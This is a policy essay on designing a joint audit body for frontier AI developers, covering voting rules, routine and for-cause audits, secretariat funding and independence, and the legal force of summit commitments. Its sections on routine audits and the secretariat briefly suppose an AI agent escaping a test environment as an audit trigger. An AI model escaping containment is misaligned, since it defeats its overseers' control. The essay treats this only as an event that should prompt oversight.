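Supporters of consensus can argue that it makes developers more willing to join and cooperate, which is a better argument than that each member deserves a veto. Companies join a joint audit body voluntarily, and a developer that fears hostile votes may never join. A body with a strict voting rule and without the most reckless developer could make the world less safe than a lenient one that included it. An audit also depends on the target's help. Its engineers have to explain the code, find the records and point out which tests matter, and they can do all this slowly if they feel that rivals have forced the audit on them. Auditors may learn more in less time if the members first talk until the target agrees.

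The argument about compliance does not favour a veto in the hard cases, even though willing cooperation is valuable. Suppose an audit finds a hidden problem half as often when the target opposes it as when the target accepts it. Under the four-of-six rule, a well-founded request against an unwilling target still produces a useful audit with probability 0.369, compared with zero under consensus. The members can also spend several days seeking the target's agreement before they vote, as the African Union's rule implies. This gives them most of the benefit of persuasion and gives the target a reason to negotiate.

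A stronger argument for a veto is that developers may refuse to join without one, but the evidence for this is mixed. The great powers insisted on a veto in the United Nations Security Council in 1945, and the organisation might not exist in its present form without it. AI has only a handful of leading developers, and each matters as much to a joint body as a great power does to the Security Council. But 193 states have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, although none can veto a challenge inspection. Governments also agreed that trade rulings would be adopted unless every member voted to reject them, because they wanted to win cases as well as avoid losing them. The chemical weapons example is weaker evidence because no state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so members have given up little by accepting the rule.

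A developer deciding whether to join would weigh the audits it might face against the audits it could demand of others. Under a consensus rule, any member could veto an audit, so it could expect almost none of either. This works badly in an assurance game, where each company wants restraint if it can trust its rivals, because a member with a veto gives the others little new reason to believe that it is complying. Consensus appeals mainly to a company that cares more about the reputation of membership than about knowing what its rivals are doing.

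The members could require consensus only to adopt a new standard or change the voting rule, where it does least harm, and let a smaller number decide whether to check compliance with a standard that all have accepted. ASEAN requires consensus to amend its charter, and Buchanan and Tullock's theory supports unanimity for constitutional decisions of this kind. A single company could then block a new standard but not an audit against an existing one. However, AI changes quickly, and one member could prevent the standards from keeping up. Giving each standard an expiry date would put some pressure on a member that objects to updating it, provided that a stricter default rule took effect when the old standard lapsed.

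### Audits that need no vote

Routine audits avoid the risk of a blocked vote. Members could schedule one every six months, or before each release of a model above a certain capability. Some events could also trigger an audit automatically, such as a reportable security breach or an agent escaping from a test environment. In the example of developer A, B would then only have to show that the event had happened, rather than persuade four competitors that A deserved suspicion.

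Routine audits also carry less stigma. Customers and investors can infer from a for-cause audit that other developers suspect something, but they learn very little from an audit that every member undergoes in turn. Rivals cannot easily use the schedule to harass a competitor, because they would have to go through any burdensome procedure themselves.

Routine audits make the choice of voting rule matter less. Suppose that a dangerous fault lasts a year, that each of two routine audits in that year has an independent 50 per cent chance of finding it, and that a for-cause audit would certainly find it. Under consensus the for-cause audit never happens, and the two routine audits find the fault with probability 0.75. Under the four-of-six rule, if some member requests a for-cause audit, the probability of finding the fault rises to 0.934. The voting rule therefore makes a difference of 18 percentage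 points, compared with 74 if there were no routine audits. If a company can hide the fault from an expected visit, routine audits are less likely to find it and the voting rule matters more.

Companies would also learn to work around a fixed trigger. A developer could keep a model just below the capability threshold or describe a breach as a minor fault, as A did. Members therefore need some power to order an unscheduled audit and need to know who decides whether a trigger applies. If the full membership must confirm each time that a threshold has been crossed, members are in effect still voting on whether to audit, and under a consensus rule any one of them can still block it. Letting the secretariat decide avoids this, as long as its staff can safely displease the company concerned.

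## Secretariat staff, money and independence

In the earlier example, developer A reported the escape of an AI agent as a minor fault, and developer B wanted auditors to examine A. If the members approve B's request, the secretariat has to choose the auditors, write down what they may examine, store their findings and tell the members if A stops cooperating. If the secretariat is weak, an approved audit can still fail.

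### Five tasks and how they fail

An audit body's secretariat drafts standards, schedules routine audits, appoints auditors, keeps the evidence and reports members that do not comply. Each task fails in a different way when there are too few staff, when the staff are on loan from members, or when members can dismiss them at will.

| Task | Too few staff | Staff on loan from members | Staff whom members can dismiss at will |
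|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting standards | Members' own lawyers write the text | Standards copy what the lenders already do | Staff drop rules that a powerful member dislikes |
| Scheduling audits | Audits fall behind new releases | Lenders learn the dates early | Staff postpone an audit when a member complains |
| Appointing auditors | The target's suggestions fill the gaps | Staff choose former colleagues | Staff avoid auditors with a strict reputation |
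| Keeping evidence | Security is weak and records go missing | Staff take rivals' secrets home | Staff hand files to a member that presses them |
| Reporting non-compliance | Nobody notices the breach | Staff soften findings about a future boss | Reports do not name the member |

Softened reports are much harder to detect than shortages, because members see only the final version of a report but notice and complain when audits run late. Such omissions are normal at ASEAN. According to Fulcrum's *ASEAN 55th anniversary*, its member states treat the secretariat as a servant. Staff may give meetings facts but not opinions, and their reports must not single out a member state, so no written record shows which government objected to which decision. An audit body with the same practices could record that "a member" had failed to fix a dangerous fault, and customers would not know which company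 to avoid.

Protecting evidence is a particular problem for small organisations. In March 2026, attackers stole an access key from the evaluator METR and used up a large amount of its computing credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR called both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security (METR, 2026). A joint body would be a more attractive target because it would hold confidential material from several developers.

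### How many people an audit body needs

A body that audits each of its six members twice a year carries out 12 routine audits a year. If each audit takes six people eight weeks, the total is 576 person-weeks, which requires about 13 auditors working 44 weeks a year. A for-cause audit that takes ten people 12 weeks adds 120 person-weeks. A body with only ten auditors could finish nine of the 12 routine audits in a year, or six if it also did the for-cause audit. Members could then delay their own routine audits by requesting a for-cause audit of another member.

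These numbers are illustrative, but a team of six has a precedent. Anthropic has given six METR researchers laptops, office space and access close to that of its own risk assessment staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Placing six people permanently at each of six developers would take 36 people. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), and needs many of them for research.

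An audit department would need several times the Frontier Model Forum's present income and a more independent board. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* gives operating revenue of $2 million for the 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025, but no headcount. If one skilled employee costs $300,000 a year with overheads, $3 million would pay for ten people and nothing else. That may be enough for the Forum's current work, which includes publishing guidance, running expert groups and managing what remains of a $12 million research fund. In March 2025 its members also signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. The six board members listed in the report work for Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly in policy or public affairs.

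Money alone would not fill the posts. METR had 20 employees in early 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, and has since grown to at most 50. Its funding has grown faster. In 2024 it received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic funding initiative, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months. CNBC compares this with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, but the figures are not directly comparable because donors may pay out a commitment over several years. At $500,000 a person, 50 staff would cost $25 million a year, so $71 million would last nearly three years. Yet METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, says it still struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based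 nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

Regular assessments could at least make the workload predictable, since a secretariat can plan hiring much more easily around a calendar than around its members' launch dates. METR's staff examined the risks at several developers in early 2026, and METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that assessing a whole company periodically is more promising than assessing each model separately at release.

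### Borrowed experts

Secondment would quickly ease the shortage, and the joint body would not have to match the members' salaries, which are far higher than most public-interest employers can pay. In American universities, median salaries for professors of philosophy, political science and economics run from $80,000 to $124,000, while an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much, according to Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*. This comparison with academics is weak evidence of what a machine-learning engineer would give up to become an auditor, but it shows how much a developer can offer even to people who don't build models. Hashim adds that access may tempt experts more than money, because outsiders cannot study the newest systems closely. An audit body could also offer access, to several companies' models rather than one.

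The prospect of a job with a developer can bias an assessor. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) also lists dependence on one company's contracts, shares in an AI company and bonuses that rise with its results. Shares matter especially for secondees, because people who leave a developer often cannot sell their equity for some time. Koivula and Tlaie compare the danger to the case of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions from consulting for Enron while auditing its books, and ignored signs of fraud. Andersen's conflict came from dependence on fees. An auditor on loan from a rival developer may instead be too harsh on the company being audited, or may carry its technical secrets back to the rival.

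Whether secondment is worth these risks depends on how much the expertise adds. If a borrowed expert finds a serious fault with probability 0.8 and reports it in full with probability 0.7, because the expert may want to work for the audited developer one day, the chance of a full report is 0.56. If a less experienced permanent auditor finds the fault with probability 0.5 and reports it in full with probability 0.95, the chance is 0.475. On these figures the expert is the better choice, as long as the expert's probability of fully reporting a fault they have found stays above 0.59.

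The permanent auditor and the borrowed expert do better together than either does alone. If the auditor writes the report and the expert passes on a finding with probability 0.7, the fault reaches the report with probability 0.95 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.56), or 0.741. This assumes that the two search independently. The gain comes from letting the expert help with the search without controlling the text. The European Commission treats its seconded national experts in a similar way. Their home governments usually keep paying them, and they assist permanent officials instead of running departments.

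Several other rules would reduce the conflict. The joint body could pay the secondees itself, require them to give up or freeze their shares, and keep them away from audits of their own employer. It could also bar them from joining a company for a year or two after auditing it. That last rule would deter the best candidates most, because they have the most to lose from a ban, and a body that already struggles to hire may attract only people without other offers. Paying permanent auditors close to the market rate would be expensive, but it would remove much of the need for secondment.

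### Appointing and removing the head

The head of the secretariat signs the reports, so a member that wants a softer report can pressure one person. The strongest warning is the case of José Bustani, who led the organisation that carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Member states re-elected him in 2000, before his first term had ended, but by early 2002 the United States wanted him out. It accused him of mismanagement. Bustani believed it objected to his efforts to bring Iraq into the convention, which would have opened Iraq to his inspectors a year before the American invasion.

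A first attempt to remove José Bustani, director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, failed in the Executive Council. In April 2002 a special conference of the member states dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Dismissal required two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions, so fewer than half of the states taking part were able to remove him. The following year the International Labour Organization's administrative tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages, but he did not get his post back. The Chemical Weapons Convention protects inspections with one of the strictest voting rules in international law, but it did not give the head of the inspectors comparable protection.

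An audit body could appoint its head for a single term of six or seven years and allow removal only for misconduct or incapacity confirmed by an independent panel. A renewable term is riskier, because the head would need the companies under audit to agree to a second one. But a secure term achieves little by itself. ASEAN's secretary-general serves five years without renewal, and the charter has no procedure for removing him, yet he has almost no power over a member. SAFA's founders have discussed candidates for its top posts, but no public account explains how they would choose or remove the people who hold them.

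### Three regional secretariats and their budgets

ASEAN, the African Union and the European Union have given their permanent staffs very different amounts of money and power.

| | ASEAN Secretariat | African Union Commission | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 100 professional officers and 300 support staff | Between about 1,500 and 2,000 | About 32,000 |
| Annual budget | About $20 million | About $600 million for the whole Union, including peace operations | About €193 billion for the whole EU in 2026, of which administration takes roughly 7 per cent |
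| Who pays | Members, in equal shares | Members, according to the size of their economies, and foreign donors | Mainly members, according to national income, plus customs duties |
| How the head takes office | National leaders appoint, by alphabetical rotation, for five years | National leaders elect by a two-thirds vote, for four years, renewable once | National leaders propose and the European Parliament elects, for five years |
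| Power over a member | Reports non-compliance to the summit | Can bring a threat to peace before the Peace and Security Council | Can take a member to court |

The ASEAN figures come from *ASEAN Bulletin Issue 6*, a commentary from the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy rather than an official account. The European figures come from the EU's own staff counts and adopted budget. Counts of African Union staff vary depending on how they treat short-term contracts, so that entry gives only a rough size. The budgets also cover different things, since most EU money goes to farmers, regions and research projects. Still, ASEAN's whole secretariat costs about $50,000 per employee a year, including buildings and travel, and its 100 professional officers service around a thousand meetings.

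ASEAN's budget is small mainly because Article 30 of its charter divides the secretariat's operating costs equally among the member states. Laos produces roughly 0.4 per cent of the region's output but paid about a tenth of the bill when ASEAN had ten members. Each extra dollar from Singapore requires another from Laos, so a body with n members and equal shares can raise at most n times what its least willing member will pay. That member has a regular chance to hold the budget down, because representatives of the member states review it every year. ASEAN (2025) describes the most recent review meeting.

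The limit affects the quality of the staff as well as their number. The Strategist's *Time to consider refinancing options for the ASEAN secretariat* found that ASEAN's salaries were on average two-thirds of those at a comparable United Nations agency in Jakarta. The equal-share rule covers only the operating budget, so richer members could pay for more through separate funds. Members sometimes pay extra for their own purposes. Timor-Leste, which joined in 2025, approved $400,000 for the secretariat unit that deals with the country, according to Tatoli's *Timor-Leste approves a financial contribution of US$400,000 to the ASEAN Secretariat* (2025). But outside partners largely drive ASEAN's project money, according to the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, and that money does not give the secretariat a budget it can manage itself.

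The members keep their contributions equal because they value the principle of "equal pay and equal say" and reasonably fear that whoever pays more will expect more influence. Equal shares also limit the damage if a member stops paying. The United States paid 22 per cent of the budget of UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, until 2011, when it stopped because UNESCO had admitted Palestine. UNESCO had to cut programmes and freeze hiring. With equal shares among ten members, losing any one of them removes only a tenth of the money.

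AI developers differ in size at least as much as ASEAN's members do. Suppose six companies would pay up to $50 million, $50 million, $40 million, $20 million, $5 million and $2 million a year for a joint body. Equal shares could not exceed $2 million each and would raise $12 million, compared with $167 million if each company paid its maximum. A formula based on revenue or computing power would therefore suit them better, with a cap on any one company's share and a reserve in case a large one stops paying. If a member that pays 30 per cent of the budget stopped paying, a reserve equal to one year's budget would cover its share for more than three years, long enough to finish any open audit of that member.

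The African Union charges members with larger economies more, and states that fall behind on payment can lose their right to vote. In 2016 its leaders agreed on a levy of 0.2 per cent on eligible imports, meant to cover all of the Union's operating costs, three-quarters of its programmes and a quarter of its peace operations. Many states never introduced the levy, and outside partners have continued to pay more than half of the total budget in recent years.

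That money lets the African Union do things that its members would not fund, but donors can withdraw it for reasons of their own. In 2016 the EU cut the allowances it paid to African Union troops in Somalia by a fifth, while the troops were still fighting. Donors may also gain influence less visibly. China paid for and built the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa. In 2018 Le Monde reported that the building's computers had been sending data to servers in Shanghai every night for five years. China denied it, and African Union officials dismissed the report. Even if the report was wrong, an audit body should not keep its evidence on equipment that a member supplied.

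### Who pays the evaluators now

METR has solved part of the funding problem by declining the companies' money. METR says its funding comes from donations by foundations, individuals and pooled funds, and it accepted no payment from OpenAI for its report on the Hugging Face attack. But its evaluations depend on free access and computing credit from the companies. A developer that disliked a report could make the next evaluation much harder by withdrawing them, even though it could not cut METR's salaries.

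Commercial evaluators are more exposed to financial pressure from developers. Anthropic is paying directly for staff from Faculty, which the consultancy Accenture owns, to test its safeguards from inside Anthropic. According to CNBC, Anthropic defended the arrangement as urgent and said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor may lose business if it publishes an unfavourable report. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) also found that outside evaluators face an imbalance of power and possible conflicts of interest, with no common rules to protect them.

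Compulsory fees to a joint body would break the direct link between a company and its auditor, because the secretariat would choose the auditors and pay them from a common fund. The members together would still control the fund, and they might all prefer a cheap body. Fixing the contributions several years in advance would help, as long as no member could reopen the formula during an audit.

### The right to start an audit

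A secretariat with an agenda right can put a request for an audit to a vote of the members, and one with a right to start can send in the auditors without a vote. Either power lets it act on suspicions that members keep to themselves.

In the six-member example from the discussion of voting rules, members bring only one well-founded suspicion in twenty to a vote, and a well-founded request wins four votes out of six with probability 0.737. The chance that a well-founded suspicion leads to an audit is then below 4 per cent. If the secretariat raises half of all well-founded suspicions, the chance rises to about 37 per cent with an agenda right, which lets staff put a request to a vote, and to 50 per cent with a right to start audits without one. Most of the improvement comes from the agenda right, which members should find easier to accept than a right to start audits. Under a consensus rule,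 however, an agenda right does not help against an unwilling target, because the target can block the audit.

The European Commission can act alone in some fields but only make proposals in others. When it suspects a cartel, it can order surprise inspections without asking the member states, and it can fine the companies up to a tenth of their turnover if it finds a breach. In the dispute over Hungary's EU funds, it could only make a proposal. It asked the Council to suspend about €7.5 billion, and the Council withheld €6.3 billion. The governments softened the measure, but the Commission's proposal meant they had to decide on a specific case without any of them having to bring it.

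A secretariat can act only on suspicions that reach it, and many would have to come from employees of the company concerned. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to embedding external assessors. Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to speak to evaluators. The body's rules could give employees a protected channel to the secretariat, which companies would accept as a condition of membership.

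### What studies of many organisations found

Political scientists have tried to measure whether independent staff make international organisations work better. In *The Independence of International Organizations* (2006), Yoram Haftel and Alexander Thompson split independence into three parts: whether an organisation can act without its members' permission, whether it is neutral between them, and whether they have delegated real authority to it. They compared about thirty regional economic organisations on formal features such as voting rules, the powers of the permanent staff and the means of settling disputes. Their measure can compare ASEAN with the EU on one scale, but it covers only formal rules, and a secretariat with strong formal powers may have too little money or be too timid to use them.

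In *Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (2015), Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks distinguished delegation from pooling, in which members decide by a vote that no single state can block. Across 72 organisations, they found that the two follow different patterns. Delegation was greater in organisations with many members and a broad range of tasks, where negotiating every decision among governments takes the most effort. A joint audit body would have few members and a narrow task, so its founders may feel little need for a strong secretariat. The reason to have one would be that the members are rivals and distrust one another, rather than that it saves negotiation.

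In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), Julia Gray classified about 70 international economic organisations from the period since the Second World War. Around 52 per cent were active, 10 per cent were dead, and 38 per cent were what she called zombies, which kept an office and held meetings but made little progress on their mandates. Organisations tended to stay active when their staff had more autonomy and when the secretariat was in a city that could attract skilled people. For an audit body, becoming a zombie may be the worst outcome, because a dormant body, unlike a closed one, might continue to certify developers that nobody had properly examined.

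None of these results proves that independence causes success, because governments that care about an organisation may give it both a strong secretariat and their cooperation. In an invented example, 50 of 100 organisations have committed members. Committed members create an independent secretariat in 80 per cent of cases and uncommitted members in 20 per cent. Organisations with committed members succeed 80 per cent of the time and the others 20 per cent, whether or not their secretariat is independent. Independence has no effect here, yet 68 per cent of the organisations with independent secretariats succeed, compared with 32 per cent of the rest.

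Gray's finding about cities is a little harder to attribute to members' commitment, since a pleasant city can attract staff even when the members are indifferent. But committed governments may also compete to host the headquarters, and attractive cities tend to be in richer countries. The studies also cover organisations of states, mostly trade organisations. AI developers are more likely than states to go bankrupt or be acquired, and trade organisations do not inspect secret technology. The studies make it plausible that staffing matters and give good reason to expect that an audit body may survive for years without doing much, but founders cannot use them to estimate how many more audits each extra dollar of budget would buy.

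### Separating standards, tools and evaluation

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, propose protecting independence by dividing the work among several organisations. They are responding to Hassabis's July plan for a standards body. Vinh Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Elham Tabassi was the chief AI adviser of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The three compare an industry-funded body to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the issuers of the securities they rated. They consider a board with an independent majority insufficient, because its public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time.

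They would separate three functions from the start, with different money for each:

- Standards, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean, would receive no money from AI companies.
- Shared testing tools would be the industry's contribution, perhaps through an engineering body such as MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks.
- Evaluations would fall to institutions with a record of public service. One possible pair is RAND, a research institute with experience of classified work, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, which defends civil rights. They would coordinate the evaluators that already exist in government, universities and non-profits.

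The division also makes secondment safer, because companies would lend engineers to build the common tools while career evaluators with their own training and conflict-of-interest rules would do the judging. Nguyen and colleagues want evaluation to become a profession in its own right rather than a step towards a job at a developer. They suggest scholarships in return for a period of service, an arrangement that American intelligence agencies already use to compete with private salaries.

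Separation is less complete than it looks, though, because testing software determines what an evaluator can measure, and an engineer who helped write it could tell their employer how to pass. The evaluators would need the right to change the tools and to keep some tests of their own, as Hassabis also wanted. The standards-writers would need a steady income from another source, and the proposal does not say who would pay. METR's commitments suggest that philanthropy could support a small group of them, but donations can stop, and a government that pays might also want to choose the standards.

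Nguyen and colleagues' second main proposal is to put funding and access in the same multiyear agreement, so that a developer could not quietly withdraw either. The agreement would include access to models that the company uses only internally. At present a developer lets evaluators in at its own discretion, under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time. The proposal would fix the weakness in METR's position, where a donor pays the salaries but the company controls the models. It would also make a refusal visible, because a developer that shut out the evaluators would be breaking a contract.

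A developer could still break the agreement openly, and the evaluators would lose its funding and access to its models. The secretariat can guard against the loss of funding by collecting several years' contributions in advance, but it cannot secure access this way because the models it will most need to examine do not exist yet.

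## What makes a summit decision binding

An announcement by company leaders becomes an enforceable duty only when it is incorporated into a binding legal instrument, and the type of instrument determines who can enforce it. Suppose the chief executives of six frontier developers announce at a summit that each company will accept joint audits. If the secretariat asks developer A for an audit date three months later, A's lawyers may well be right to reply that the company has no duty to let anyone in.

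### From communiqué to directly applicable law

A commitment can take six main forms, which the table lists from the weakest to the strongest.

| Form | Who can enforce it | What a breach usually costs |
|---|---|---|
| Communiqué | Nobody | Embarrassment at the next meeting |
| Public pledge | Nobody directly, though a regulator or investors may act if the pledge misled people | Bad publicity, occasionally a penalty for deception |
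| Membership contract | The body or the other members, in court or before an arbitrator | Damages, loss of a certificate or expulsion |
| Treaty | Other states, before an international court only if both sides accept its authority | Retaliation and lost trust between governments |
| National statute | Regulators, prosecutors and national courts | Fines, orders to stop, sometimes prison |
| Directly applicable law | National courts in every member state, and often the organisation's own court | Much the same as under a statute, but in all member states at once |

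Officials usually word a communiqué, the text that leaders issue at the end of a meeting, to avoid creating duties. In a public pledge, a named company states what it will do, so outsiders can compare its conduct with its promise, but they can rarely sue. The main exception in the United States is the law against deceptive business practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. If a company told customers that outside auditors had checked its safeguards when none had, the FTC could treat the statement as deception. The case would be harder against a company that sincerely promised an audit and later changed its mind.

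A membership contract suits an association of companies best. American courts generally enforce an agreement only if the parties meant to be bound and the terms are definite enough for a judge to tell whether someone has broken them. A promise to "accept joint audits" is probably too vague, but a duty to admit named auditors within ten days of a written request and show them listed records would probably be definite enough.

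Treaties bind states, so a government that has joined one must usually pass a statute before an inspector can enter a private laboratory. EU regulations need no such statute because Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes them directly applicable in every member state. Euratom, the European nuclear community, uses law of this kind for its inspections. Companies can create something similar by contract if each agrees, on joining the body, that standards adopted later will bind it from a set date without a new signature. A developer could still break the contract or leave, but it could not avoid a standard simply by never adopting it.

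### Legal duty and actual compliance

A decision can bind members in law without changing what they do. In September 2015 the EU's Council decided to relocate 120,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece to other member states, outvoting the Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia. Together with an earlier decision, this brought the total to 160,000, but governments eventually relocated only about 35,000. The Czech Republic took 12 people. Hungary and Poland took nobody, although an earlier Polish government had voted for the plan. The scheme expired in 2017, and the EU's Court of Justice did not rule until April 2020 that all three countries had broken EU law.

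Five years after the relocation vote, a text with no legal force had more effect than that vote. The regulation that later let the Council withhold €6.3 billion from Hungary applied from January 2021. In December 2020, to win Hungarian and Polish support for the EU budget, national leaders had stated in their conclusions that the European Commission would propose no measures under the regulation until the Court had ruled on its validity. The European Parliament objected that leaders could not suspend a law, but the Commission waited. It opened its first case in April 2022, two months after the Court upheld the regulation.

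A developer deciding whether to comply would compare the cost of an audit with the expected cost of refusing it. In a hypothetical case, an audit would cost developer A $200 million by delaying a release. Refusing would cost it $20 million in lost reputation, plus $500 million in damages if the membership contract is enforced. If A puts the chance of enforcement at 30 per cent, the expected cost of refusing is $170 million, so A refuses. It accepts only if it thinks the chance is above 36 per cent. Without the contract, A would refuse any audit that cost more than $20 million.

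### Where regional decisions get lost

ASEAN summit decisions often go unimplemented because it is unclear whether they are obligations. The ASEAN charter makes the summit the supreme policy-making body, and Article 5 requires members to take all necessary measures, including legislation, to comply with the obligations of membership. But the charter does not state that every summit decision is such an obligation. Members put most of their firm commitments into separate treaties, which each state must then ratify. Summit decisions are made by consensus, but this has not ensured action at home. In April 2021 the leaders agreed on five points with the head of Myanmar's military government, starting with an immediate end to violence. Within days he described the points as suggestions that he would consider once the country was stable, and the violence continued.

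The Eminent Persons Group, which advised on the contents of the ASEAN charter in 2006, concluded that ASEAN had enough vision and plans but failed to ensure that members complied. An often-repeated estimate is that members carry out about 30 per cent of ASEAN agreements, but it does not seem to rest on any published count.

ASEAN's scorecard for its economic community has the best numbers, and they show how much a completion rate can depend on what is counted. By the end of 2011, members had completed 187 of 277 measures, or 67.5 per cent. By October 2015 the headline rate was 92.7 per cent, but this covered only priority measures, of which members had completed 469 of 506. On the full list of 611 measures the rate was 79.5 per cent, which implies that members had completed only about one in six of the measures outside the priority list. The scorecard also relied on governments to report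 their own progress. A joint audit body that published a compliance rate would need to fix the list of duties in advance and have someone other than the members check the entries.

Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, has a clearer legal rule, but many of its decisions have not taken effect. Article 42 of its Protocol of Ouro Preto (1994) makes the rules of its main organs binding but requires members to incorporate them into national law where necessary. Under Article 40, a rule takes effect in all members at the same time, 30 days after the secretariat announces that every member has incorporated it. Counts from the 2000s generally found that about half or fewer of the rules that needed incorporation had been incorporated by every member.

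Under simultaneous entry into force, a rule takes effect only when every member has incorporated it, so the slowest member determines when it starts. If each of four states independently incorporates a rule with probability 0.85, the chance that all do so is 52 per cent, and with six members it is 38 per cent. The design sensibly ensures that no state has to open its market before its neighbours do, and AI developers in an assurance game might want the same protection. But if a standard took effect only after six companies had amended their internal rules, any one of them could block it after the vote by not amending its own. A fixed starting date for all would protect early adopters nearly as well, provided that members had agreed to it in the contract.

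The duty to incorporate is still legally binding. In 2002 a Mercosur arbitral tribunal found that Brazil had breached the protocol by failing to incorporate several rules on pesticides and similar products, some of them adopted in 1996, and gave it 120 days to comply. Argentina, whose exporters wanted the rules, had to bring the case. A member of an audit body might not sue over another member's failure to incorporate a standard unless it lost customers as a result.

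The African Union's main gap was in its records of whether members carried out decisions. The other leaders had asked Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, to plan a reform, and in January 2017 he reported that their assembly had adopted more than 1,500 resolutions and that there was no easy way to tell how many had been implemented. He called this a "crisis of implementation". Without that information, a government that ignored a decision ran little risk that anyone would notice. Under the assembly's rules of procedure, regulations and directives bind members, while recommendations and declarations do not. But the assembly labels many texts simply as "decisions", which leaves it unclear whether they are binding.

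African Union treaties have clearer legal force but can take years to acquire it. Leaders adopted the Union's convention on cyber security and personal data in June 2014, but it needed 15 ratifications and did not enter into force until June 2023. The agreement on a continental free trade area needed 22 ratifications and got them in little more than a year. Governments evidently can ratify quickly when they want a treaty to take effect, so the procedure alone does not explain the cyber security convention's delay.

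In the EU, by contrast, leaders' decisions are not meant to bind anyone directly. Under Article 15 of the Treaty on European Union, the European Council sets political directions and priorities but cannot legislate. Its conclusions create duties for companies only through legislation. In October 2020, for example, the leaders asked the Commission for a clear definition of high-risk AI systems. The Commission proposed a law in April 2021, and the AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Many conclusions never become law, and there seems to be no official count of how many do.

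Once the EU has adopted a law, member states are much less likely to leave it unincorporated. Governments must turn EU directives into national law by a deadline, and the Commission's single market scoreboard has usually shown about 1 per cent of directives overdue in the average member state. The Commission lists overdue directives and can take late governments to court, where they may face fines. The rate measures whether governments have passed the legislation, not whether firms comply with it, and it is not comparable with Mercosur's or ASEAN's. Even so, it is good evidence that a named official with a list, a deadline and the power to sue can prevent most failures to incorporate decisions into national law.

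### The Seoul commitments

The main attempt to collect common safety promises from AI companies was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the level of risk the company would consider intolerable and explain what it would do if a model came close to that level. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below its own threshold. The commitments created no auditor or penalty, and the companies' only promise about involving outsiders was to explain how they would do so, if at all.

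METR's 2025 surveys list 12 companies with frontier safety policies, all of them among the 20 that signed the commitments in Seoul. About 60 per cent of the signatories therefore kept the simplest promise, which was to publish a policy. xAI issued a draft in time for the Paris summit, promised a final version within three months, and published it in August 2025. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracked the commitments, publicised the missed deadline, and this publicity was the only penalty the commitments imposed.

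Publication is also weak evidence of quality. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practice of all 12 would have reached only 52 per cent. The criteria are stricter than the Seoul text, so a company could score low without breaking its promise. But the low scores suggest each company set itself fairly easy standards, which the text allowed.

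Vague wording also makes breaches hard to prove. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments, because it had made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model widely available weeks before publishing detailed safety information. Google said it was honouring its public commitments. The dispute was not resolved, because no institution had the job of deciding who was right.

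The later summits did not fill that gap. In Paris, the leaders' statement noted the voluntary commitments from earlier meetings, but neither the United States nor Britain signed it, and the leaders set up no company-by-company review. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the emphasis moved further from binding rules. According to MeriTalk, the declaration stresses "industry-led voluntary measures" alongside technical solutions and policies that enable innovation, whereas the declaration from the first summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, focused heavily on safety. The companies' new pledges in New Delhi were mainly about data on how people use AI and tests in more languages. By then, any signatory that had not published a framework was a year past the deadline, and apparently no one had required it to explain why.

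### The promises of 2023

Researchers have more systematically examined an earlier set of voluntary commitments, which seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made to President Biden's White House in July 2023. Some of the commitments called for outside oversight, but they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account (Fortune, 2023). Eight more companies, including Cohere and Nvidia, joined in September, and Apple followed in 2024.

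In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments to score all 16 companies on what they had disclosed. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, the numerical parameters that would let a thief run the model. The average there was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

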